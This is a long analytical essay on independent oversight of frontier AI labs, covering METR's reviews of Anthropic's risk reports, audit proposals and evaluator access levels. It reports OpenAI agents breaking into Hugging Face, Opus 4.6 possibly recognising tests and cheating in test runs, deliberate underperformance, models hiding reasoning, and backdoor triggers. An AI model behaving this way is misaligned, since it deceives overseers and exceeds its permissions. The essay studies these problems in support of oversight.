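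The students chose the papers by hand, and commenters thought 200 papers was too few. Fellowship programmes run by nonprofits may also make universities look more central than they are, because fellows often list the university where they are studying. People do move between institutions, but this can weaken universities as well as connect them. Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. Such moves bring experienced researchers into the field but may leave students with fewer teachers.

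### Whether theory can change frontier models

The most serious objection to this kind of work comes from Resolution itself, which wrote that none of the existing theory nonprofits has yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier. It says this is mainly because small groups cannot afford the engineering needed to turn a theorem into a training method. Its answer is to put theorists and engineers together and give them AI tools that have recently become good at mathematics and coding.

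The field's history gives reasons to doubt the case for independent groups. Labs largely developed learning from human feedback, today's main alignment technique, and Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, helped establish it at OpenAI and DeepMind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute long promoted agent foundations but later moved away from it. According to Delaney and colleagues, the institute had become pessimistic about getting significant results in time.

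Lack of engineering may not be the only obstacle. Labs tend to neglect research that is expensive or would make their models less capable, and they have the same reasons not to use its results. RESI expects labs to adopt methods that offer more assurance without making models less useful, since safety concerns already delay some releases. This is plausible, but it does not help a method like Scientist AI, whose main drawback is that it makes models less useful. If labs would adopt a successful outside idea only half the time, the gain from supporting it in the last row of the table falls from 4.5 points to about 2.3.

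Theorists also disagree about how much time they have. Gillen thinks his team's work, like most AI safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he considers efforts to delay or stop the race a higher priority. On whether its own approach is fast enough, RESI says "It has to be", and argues that definitions and proofs of impossibility can improve current systems before the larger theory is finished.

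Independent groups may find negative results the easiest to put to use. A new training method affects a frontier model only if a lab adopts it, but a convincing demonstration that an existing method will fail could also persuade governments and the public. Resolution has said it will look for such obstacles as well as solutions.

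## The case for independent groups as a check on the labs

Independent groups can be valuable even if they never find a better way to align AI. When a lab tells the public that its models are safe to use, an outsider can examine the evidence and report whether it supports the claim. Many people think this outsider should have no stake in the answer, because a lab that finds its own model too dangerous may have to withhold it while competitors continue.

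Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to do this kind of work at METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many former colleagues want to do what is right and are terrified of the systems they are building, but that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. Employees who object can leave and let someone less careful take their place, or stay and risk taking part in enormous harm.

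Benton wants the industry to limit the pace of AI progress. Benton thinks the technical tools for this can be built, but does not expect the political will to appear while "the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". A lab could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. Benton therefore wants labs to disclose how fast their models are improving, report incidents and near misses, and let outsiders verify that they meet minimum safety standards. Benton hopes that showing independent checks are possible will change the companies' incentives.

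### Why a lab's own word may not be enough

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit institute AVERI to promote independent audits of frontier AI. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), Brundage said that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts and that the companies "kind of write their own rules."

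The institute makes its main case in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which argues that labs' assessments of themselves suffer from bad incentives and limited understanding. Managers who want to launch on time may press a safety team to narrow its assessment or approve a model early. Even without such pressure, members of a close-knit team may keep their doubts to themselves, and they may not know enough about some of the harms their model could cause. Auditors who work with several labs could also compare them and pass on good practice.

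Labs could publish more than they do, but Brundage and colleagues don't think this would be enough. Some details would help criminals or competitors, and others need an expert to interpret them. Financial auditors deal with a similar problem by reading a company's confidential records and publishing a conclusion that outsiders can rely on.

Several of the paper's authors work for METR or Apollo Research, which would probably get more work if labs adopted the proposal. But at least one lab accepts much of the argument. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and share their conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the labs' industry association, stressed that outside assessments complement rather than replace a lab's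 internal safety processes, and Brundage and colleagues agree.

METR argued in January 2025 that testing a model just before launch is not enough, because models can be dangerous before their public release. Labs often use their best models internally for months before release, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, and no federal framework in the United States requires independent assessment of the risks from this use. The article adds that the companies' internal monitoring for misbehaviour has exploitable weaknesses.

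In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, METR made a similar case for investigating incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants labs to keep systematic records of incidents and have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would establish what the agent did, whether it tried to deceive people and whether it might have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, such as a training run that rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the lab's planned fix would address it.

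This would require much more access than most outside researchers have. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested narrower investigations to establish the basic facts sooner. The lab could do all this itself, but it has an interest in finding that the problem was small and has already been fixed.

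### What a second opinion is worth

A simple calculation shows why a reviewer's independence matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader is 86% confident in a safety claim after reading the lab's report, and that a reviewer would endorse a sound claim 90% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time.

Out of 1,000 such claims, 860 would be sound, and the reviewer would endorse 774 of those, along with 42 of the 140 unsound claims. Since 774 of the 816 endorsed claims are sound, an endorsement should raise the reader's confidence from 86% to about 95%.

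If dependence on the lab makes the reviewer endorse 80% of unsound claims, or 112 of 140, then 774 of the 886 endorsed claims are sound. An endorsement therefore raises the reader's confidence only from 86% to 87%, even though the reviewer still judges sound claims as well as before.

Reviewers can depend on a lab for information as well as money. A reviewer who sees only the evidence a lab has selected may miss the same problem the lab missed and endorse an unsound claim in good faith. Having independent access to information can therefore matter as much as having independent funding.

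An independent reviewer's refusal to endorse a claim would change the reader's confidence much more than an endorsement would. In this example the reviewer would refuse to endorse 86 sound claims and 98 unsound ones, so a refusal should lower the reader's confidence from 86% to 47%. But if a lab can block a critical review and nobody knows that the reviewer was at work, the reader's confidence will stay at 86%.

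### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports set out its evidence and arguments about how dangerous its models are. METR reviews these reports mainly by looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's case, rather than building its own from scratch. It classifies its objections as minor, significant or critical. A critical objection is serious enough to make METR disagree with the main conclusion.

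The first report concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk from Anthropic's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in October 2025. For the review, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report, a draft review by its own stress-testing team, sample data from its alignment tests and written answers to a checklist of METR's assumptions.

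METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. It disagreed mainly about how well Anthropic could detect bad intentions in the models. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory pursue harmful goals almost by instinct, without writing out reasoning that would reveal them. It considered this unlikely, and thought the model's limited abilities would prevent serious sabotage anyway.

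METR's questions also exposed a mistake in Anthropic's account of its training. A model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, can help people notice bad intentions. But if training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to hide it. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

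Anthropic made other changes too. It told readers that it had given METR a confidential estimate of how far it had scaled up training for Opus 4, which METR considered important to the argument. An earlier draft of METR's review had six significant and 17 minor objections. The published review had three significant and nine minor ones, some of them new.

#### March 2026

Anthropic made much the same claim about a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided a draft of its internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages removed from the public version of its report. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

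METR's strongest objection was that Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as artificial and behaved well for that reason. It also thought Anthropic had too little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. In its own tests of how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not tested or checked the two models in the same way. METR took this and other bad behaviour as a sign that Anthropic's assessment might have missed more serious faults, though cheating on a test is far less serious than sabotage.

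Anthropic revised its report and sent METR the new version on 3 March. In its second review, METR dropped two significant and six minor objections. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had focused on harmful goals that arise during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although other stages of training could also produce them. The other was that Anthropic had not said clearly enough which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR kept its objection about models recognising tests, which would have taken new experiments to answer.

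#### May 2026

METR was most critical in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The company used AI research as an early warning for other fields, because it understands that field best, and argued that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level AI researcher. The model did too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be useful, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

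For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided the survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants, an internal review, and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating its research. METR judged that the section's conclusion was not adequately supported by the section itself.

The survey was the main reason. Its most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months with modest improvements to its tools, and the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was close to zero. Participants also read in the survey that Anthropic would use it to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and the table containing the key question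 referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing could lead people to understate what the model could do. It also doubted that employees could judge this accurately, because its earlier experiments found that software developers misjudge how much AI affects their work.

Five of the 16 participants had given a more worrying answer at first. Three thought a replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify what they meant, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

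Even a better survey would have left gaps in the argument. AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the overall direction. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would give early warning of danger in fields such as biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research after months of public use. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

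METR published an original review of the report as Anthropic first supplied it, and an updated review that allowed for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. In the original, METR raised a significant objection to how Anthropic had counted the survey results, because Anthropic had recorded a no for one of the five employees, who never directly answered the key question after the follow-up. METR removed that objection from the updated review, along with a minor one about Anthropic leaving out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the model's tools.

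The overall verdict was the same in both versions, and METR advised readers to use the original. Anthropic could correct the count by rewriting a sentence, but not the survey's design. METR's criticism should have made a reader who trusted the survey less confident in Anthropic's conclusion, and METR's separate evidence should then have made that reader more confident again.

#### Later reviews

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) introduced a new threshold for automated AI research and changed the rules for reviewing such reports. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review "relatively lightweight" because they had used only the internal version of the report.

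METR had much more access for its November review of the section on automated research. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", and that it had called a larger effect plausible in the private version. Only someone who had read both versions could have told the public about this difference.

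### How much reviewers take on trust

One objection is that METR got much of its evidence from the company it was checking. In 2025, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how far the company had scaled up training. It wanted to interview employees to check the company's written answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. METR said afterwards that it had taken many statements on good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

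This is a serious limitation, but a reviewer can find mistakes without being able to prove that a company is honest. METR discovered the problem with training pressure by asking for details, without inspecting the training records itself. Specific written answers also make it riskier for a company to lie. METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers to the checklist, so that those who knew the facts could notice a false answer. Some of METR's evidence, such as the cheating it saw in its own tests, did not depend on Anthropic's word.

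When a lab answers a reviewer's questions privately, the review can become more accurate but harder for readers to check. In March 2026, METR withdrew or softened several objections because of information that Anthropic had not published. Some of this information counted against Anthropic, which admitted to problems with its tests of whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported, which was slightly reassuring, but the admission made METR more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

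Anthropic could also veto the reviews of March, May and October 2026, but it did not. For the first two, it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if the review never appeared. METR wanted future agreements to let Anthropic remove sensitive information but not block a whole review.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) accompanied the November review. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted from the report most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR described what was missing, so readers knew how far they were relying on its judgement.

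Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state how much they took on trust, using four levels of assurance. At the first level, which they considered the best current practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what a company tells them. At the second, their near-term goal for the leading labs, auditors see more private information and examine the whole company. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, which should reduce how much METR has to take on trust.

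Brundage and colleagues also recommend a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors. Benton announced the move to METR only two weeks after leaving Anthropic.

It is not yet clear from METR's record how reliably it would reject an unsound claim. METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews from October 2025 to May 2026. A good reviewer would have done the same if the risk was low, but so would a reviewer under Anthropic's influence. METR also made detailed criticisms and later disagreed about the early warning threshold, which is evidence that it does not simply approve what Anthropic writes.

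In reviewing Opus 4.6, METR was also reassured that the public had used the model for weeks or months without a disaster. A new model that a lab uses only internally has no such record. To judge such a model before anything goes wrong, reviewers would have to trust the lab more or see much more of what happens inside it.

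## The case against working on the labs' terms

Some critics accept that labs have the best evidence and that reviewers can find mistakes in it, but think researchers give up too much in return for access. Some of them want safety-minded employees to leave the labs. Others want universities and nonprofits to stop lending the labs credibility, or want governments to legally require the access that labs now give voluntarily. A person can consistently hold one of these views without the others. Joe Benton left Anthropic but joined METR, which relies on the labs for access. Someone who wants compulsory access can use voluntary access until there is a law.

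### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

The best-known appeal to lab employees is an open letter from Yoshua Bengio (2026) to the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. Transformer, a publication about AI, ran it on 8 October under the title *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

Bengio argues partly from his own experience of playing down colleagues' warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He changed course only after ChatGPT appeared. He asks lab employees to consider honestly whether they want to take part in an effort that may be endangering humanity. He thinks safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that America must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's claim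 that only it would use such AI morally.

He does not condemn people who stay, and grants that they have "real reasons", above all far more information and resources than the public has. He therefore does not dispute most of the case for inside access in his letter, but he denies that the access is doing enough good.

Bengio offers these employees an alternative, his nonprofit LawZero. Fortune (2025) reports that it began in June 2025 with $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, and LawZero says it started with a technical team of just over 15. Bengio writes that Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million in October 2026 and that LawZero has a plan to secure billions more. Because he is recruiting employees as well as warning them, his offer deserves a close look. Critics think Scientist AI, the system LawZero is working on, may arrive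 too late because frontier models improve so fast and are so expensive to match. An employee who moves to LawZero gives up some influence over today's models for a chance to help replace them.

Leaving a lab can also draw attention to a danger. Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In September 2026 he resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged over the following days, though calls for a slowdown from the companies' own chief executives also contributed.

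Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that others had left labs with similar warnings, but that this time important Anthropic staff publicly agreed with Coxon. One was Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to ensure that a system more capable than people would obey its creators. Outsiders can't easily check a departing employee's claims about a secretive company, so it matters when a colleague who still works there confirms them.

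In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky argued for staying at AI companies. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and he told listeners that he was not neutral. He thinks that if everyone who shares his fears avoided AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He also thinks too many companies would race even if others slowed down, because they do not believe in the risks or do not care about them.

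Later events fit this account less well. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its progress. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. Bengio says that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei gave speeches very similar to his own at the UN Security Council. If they are sincere, the leading companies do have a coordination problem. But calling for a slowdown is easy, and Bengio thinks the chief executives aren't acting like people who believe they have a choice.

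*Pacing the Frontier* also shows that employees can organise without resigning. But they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development, and did not ask their employers to slow down.

Carlsmith joined Anthropic despite believing that the technology it builds has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He thinks a wiser world would not let any company try to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. He joined because labs are unusually well placed to do some useful work, such as sharing credible evidence of danger. But he is wary of plans that need Anthropic to seriously harm its business, and wishes he were more confident that it would drop out of the race if that became right. Employees might win many improvements that do the business little harm and still be unable to stop a dangerous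 model.

### Whether outsiders lend the labs credibility

Safety-washing means using safety research or outside reviewers to look more responsible than one is. In the early 2024 essay *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen argued that looking serious about safety helps labs recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers.

Fortune (2024) provides some support for the claim about recruitment, reporting that engineers might avoid companies they considered reckless and that Anthropic had benefited most. Karnofsky agrees that a good reputation helps a lab hire, but he welcomes this because it gives competitors a reason to become more responsible too. That incentive works only if recruits can tell a careful company from one that only has good publicity, which is hard without information from outside the company.

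Outsiders can improve a lab's image without taking its money. Ellen criticised 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, for advertising lab jobs, some unrelated to safety, as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. A commenter compared this to a brand partnership, in which one organisation benefits from the other's good reputation. 80,000 Hours replied that a lab job, even one outside safety, could be the best step for some readers, and that it had published advice on the drawbacks. Ellen objected that many people would apply without reading the advice.

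Evaluators face a similar problem. METR's reviews of Anthropic contain detailed objections, but a busy reader may remember only that METR agreed the risk was very low. Carlsmith tried to limit this effect by publishing his disagreements with Anthropic before he started work there. He and the company also agreed that he would need its approval only for what he wrote about his work there.

#### The academic critique

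Academics were arguing about corporate influence before most of today's evaluators existed. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. In 1954, as evidence linked smoking to cancer, tobacco companies promised in more than 400 newspapers to cooperate with the people who protect public health. They set up a council to fund independent scientists, and by 1986 it had spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people who chose the projects, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. At a trial in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools the council had supported. A funded study could therefore be sound and still help the industry.

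Abdalla and Abdalla found parallels in the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others founded in 2016. Some nonprofit members concluded that they had no power in it and that their presence served "a legitimating function". Access Now, a human rights organisation, left because it did not find that the partnership had changed how the companies behaved. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, only one ethics workshop between 2015 and 2019 had no organiser from a big technology company. It was about finance and featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

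Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money influences research whatever the donor intends. They do not claim that technology companies set out to distort research, but they point out that the tobacco industry's motives came to light only through lawsuits. They would rather end or severely limit financial ties than simply disclose them.

The comparison with tobacco is less convincing for AI safety than for technology funding in general. Labs publish research on the dangers of their own products, such as Anthropic's blackmail experiments. Scientists could also study smoking without a tobacco company's permission, by buying cigarettes and following smokers' health. AI researchers cannot buy an unreleased model, so they lose more by cutting ties with a lab.

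*The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) criticizes academic researchers' dependence on AI companies. Whittaker attributes the celebrated advances in AI mainly to data and computing power that a few companies control, and argues that this control gives them influence over the universities that want to study AI and over what the public learns about it. Whittaker compares their position to that of the Cold War American military, which shaped academic research and punished dissenters.

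Timnit Gebru's departure from Google is the most famous example of such a conflict. In 2020 Gebru co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI and helped write a paper on the risks of large language models, including their environmental impact and biases. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for complying and said she would plan her departure if Google didn't meet them. In December Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru says Google fired her. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), with money from charitable foundations, to do research outside the big technology companies.

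*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* still came out in March 2021. Two of its authors worked at the University of Washington, and it appeared at FAccT, a conference on technology's social effects that Google had sponsored in each of its first three years. Although Google could push out an employee, it had no way to suppress work she shared with people elsewhere. The episode supports the case for collaboration between insiders and outsiders as well as the case for independence. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, however, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) described a "manufactured consensus" at the conference and wanted it to encourage more open challenges to power.

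#### What refusal would cost

People who collaborate with labs reply that refusing would end the only access they have. If METR had declined to review Anthropic's first sabotage report, Anthropic might never have rechecked its mistaken claim about training pressure. Refusing also puts little pressure on a lab that can find a less demanding reviewer.

Collaborators also know that a lab can easily end their access. OpenAI fired three of its safety staff in October 2026, including Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said they feared that the company would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. They asked it to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an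 employee's. They also said they had worked within the company's norms and were not the source of a leak to the press.

Their letter gives one side of a dispute, so it does not show whether OpenAI treated them fairly. But the danger they describe does not depend on that. An evaluator relies on particular employees to answer its questions, and those employees may become more guarded if they are unsure which conversations could get them fired.

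### Whether the law should require access

A legal duty would make access less dependent on a company's goodwill. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined 400 scientists in a letter calling for an international AI regulator and for AI breaches to be made public (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (The News International, 2026) linked the appeal to recent cyberattacks that had exposed weaknesses in how AI is tested and contained.

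Earlier that month, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued that AI labs should be run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). An American nuclear plant needs a licence to operate, and government inspectors work on site whether or not the owner wants them there. AI labs face no comparable federal requirement.

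Benton adds that companies need "legal cover" to slow down together, because agreeing to do so could currently expose them to antitrust liability. Legislation may therefore have to permit some cooperation between labs as well as require them to be open.

A government inspectorate might not help independent researchers. Inspectors might keep their findings secret, or answer to ministers who want the industry to grow. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) extend the older critique of university funding to governments, which they accuse of complicity in the industry's interference with regulation. If qualified outsiders had their own right of access, the public would depend less on one regulator, but somebody would have to decide who qualified and how to keep the models secure.

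Defenders of voluntary access say it gives lawmakers something to copy. Karnofsky thinks AI cannot become truly low-risk without government policy, but that labs can try out rules first. He draws on Open Philanthropy's experience with animal welfare, where campaigners it funded found that companies would often promise to switch to cage-free eggs after a small protest, whereas every line of a law met opposition. He guessed that companies had kept about half of the promises, perhaps more.

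This example also strengthens the case for legislation, since many of the promises may have failed. Karnofsky says the method works only for measures that place little burden on the company. A lab gives up little by letting outsiders read a safety report, but it could lose a lot by letting them publish a finding that delays a launch. Lawmakers would also have to choose carefully what to copy. If they had written the terms of METR's spring 2026 reviews into law, Anthropic would have a legal right to veto its reviewers.

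Bengio backed the call for a regulator, but in the same month he wrote that he did not expect sufficient government regulation in time. Anyone who shares both views has a reason to keep using voluntary access for now.

### How far labs can be moved from inside

Each side makes assumptions about how labs respond to pressure, and evidence could count against most of them.

| Argument | Assumption about labs | Evidence that would count against it |
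|---|---|---|
| Safety-minded staff should leave | Staff who stay cannot make a lab accept large costs | A lab delays or cancels a profitable model because its staff object |
| Departures leave labs less careful | Replacements care less, and staff attitudes affect decisions | Safety work and release decisions stay much the same after careful people leave |
| Outsiders should refuse to lend credibility | A lab gains trust from a review whatever it finds | Customers, recruits or lawmakers trust a lab less after a critical review |
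| Refusal ends the only access | A lab will not offer better terms to win a reviewer back | A lab improves its terms after a reviewer declines |
| The law should require access | Labs will not volunteer access that could hurt them badly | A lab keeps access open after several damaging findings |
| Voluntary practice helps lawmakers | Labs will try out terms that are worth copying | Laws based on voluntary terms let labs block criticism |

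The claims about departures are the hardest to test. Labs have lost prominent safety staff several times, but over the same period they also faced new competitors, more capable models and more public attention. Even if their safety work got worse, the departures might not be the cause. Private disagreements also leave little public evidence, so outsiders may never learn that an employee's objection stopped a release.

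Claims about access are easier to check because evaluators can publish their terms. Anyone can see, for example, whether METR's later agreements with Anthropic still include a veto. If OpenAI keeps its promise of continuing access even after findings that embarrass it, the case for compelling labs to grant access will be weaker. If it narrows METR's access after the October firings, outsiders will have less reason to rely on voluntary promises.

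## Whether outsiders can get the models, computing power and staff they need

The access an independent researcher needs from a lab depends on the research question. A researcher studying whether a training method makes models more honest can often use a model that anyone can download, but one testing whether a lab's next product could help a terrorist needs that product, preferably weeks before customers get it. An institute can use money to buy computing power and attract staff, but not to get an unreleased model that a lab doesn't want to share.

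### What researchers can do with public models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Researchers can retrain these open-weight models, watch their internal activity and remove their safeguards without asking anyone. This is better access than most official evaluators have to closed models. Researchers can use it to study how training shapes behaviour, check whether an interpretability tool detects a fault they planted, or measure how easily someone could undo a model's safety training. Theorists need even less from the labs. Resolution plans small and medium-sized experiments but "no large training runs".

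Outsiders can also test models that are already on sale, for instance to see whether users can get around their safeguards with certain prompts. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a poor way to find out how dangerous a model could be. A product's filters can hide what the underlying model can do, and limits on the number of requests can stop evaluators from collecting enough results. The findings also come too late to help the lab decide whether to release the model.

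Outsiders also cannot use public models to check whether a lab has described an unreleased model accurately. They need the lab's cooperation, or a law that compels it, to do that.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: how much of the model evaluators can examine, what the lab tells them about it, and how long they have.

Black-box access lets evaluators question the model and read its answers and sometimes its chain of thought. Grey-box access lets them see some of the model's internal workings and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. White-box access lets them see and change all its internal activity, and choose what further training rewards. The paper combines these types of model access with information and time to make three access levels.

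| | Level 1 | Level 2 also includes | Level 3 also includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access before release, including the chain of thought, versions from earlier in training and versions without safety training; evaluators can switch filters off | Fine-tuning; the probability of each token the model produces; control over how it picks tokens; the filters' responses | White-box access; direct access to the filters |
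| Information | Risky topics included in or left out of the training data; the model's standing instructions and tools; the lab's statements about its own tests; details of safeguards | How the lab has configured the model and its tools; a detailed description of the lab's test methods | A breakdown of the training data; full test reports and transcripts; the data used for safety training; rules on staff access |
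| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Even larger jumps, especially if the release decision depends on the results |

Even the lowest level of access is more than some evaluators have recently received. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no lab that had given outside evaluators either more than 20 business days or white-box access to a closed model, though they relied on public documents and may have missed confidential arrangements. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access later that year.

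### Which mistakes more access prevents

The most dangerous mistake is a false negative, in which evaluators fail to find an ability that the model has. One cause is that they can sample only a tiny fraction of what a model might do. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance. With level 2 access, the evaluator could calculate that answer's probability directly by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but only if they know which answer to look for.

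Evaluators may also mistake a model's refusal for inability. A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen may not know how, or its safety training may be preventing it from answering. Testing a version without that training helps to distinguish the two, which is why such a version belongs in level 1. Some models may also deliberately underperform on tests. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that ordinary questions do not, and researchers working on open models have found signs of deliberate underperformance in the models' internal activity.

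Information about the model can prevent mistakes that testing alone would not. With level 3 information about the training data, for example, evaluators might have discovered before Sonnet 4.5 was released that Anthropic had trained it on scenarios resembling the blackmail test.

More access can also prevent false positives, in which evaluators overestimate a danger. With more time, they can fix faulty software and repeat tests that gave surprising results. Charnock and colleagues warn that one kind of access does not replace another. For example, evaluators with black-box access would find it very hard to detect that a model had been trained to misbehave only when it sees a secret phrase, even if they had the full training data. Similarly, hundreds of pages of records are of little use to evaluators who have only three days to read them.

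The paper gives sensible reasons to expect better results with each added level of access, but it does not measure the improvement. The evidence for white-box methods comes mostly from open models, on which researchers can try them freely. A few trials in which separate teams evaluated the same closed model with different levels of access would show how much the extra access helps.

### What access costs the labs

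Deeper access makes it easier to steal or misuse a lab's work. Evaluators could use token probabilities to infer a closed model's size and design, and with white-box access they might recover some of its weights. A list of weaknesses in the model's filters would help criminals. Evaluators who work with several labs might also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to spread good safety practice in this way, but a lab cannot easily ensure that auditors pass on only its safety methods.

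Giving outsiders access also takes up the time of lab employees, who have to prepare the model, answer questions and supervise the visitors. A long evaluation may delay a release, and if the lab keeps improving the model in the meantime, the evaluators may be judging a version that nobody will use.

Charnock and colleagues propose safeguards that other industries already use:

- Evaluators work through an interface on the lab's servers, so the weights never leave the company.
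- Their accounts give them only what they need and expire automatically, and the lab keeps a record of everything they open.
- They read the most sensitive documents on site, under escort, after the lab has checked their backgrounds.
- They sign confidentiality agreements.
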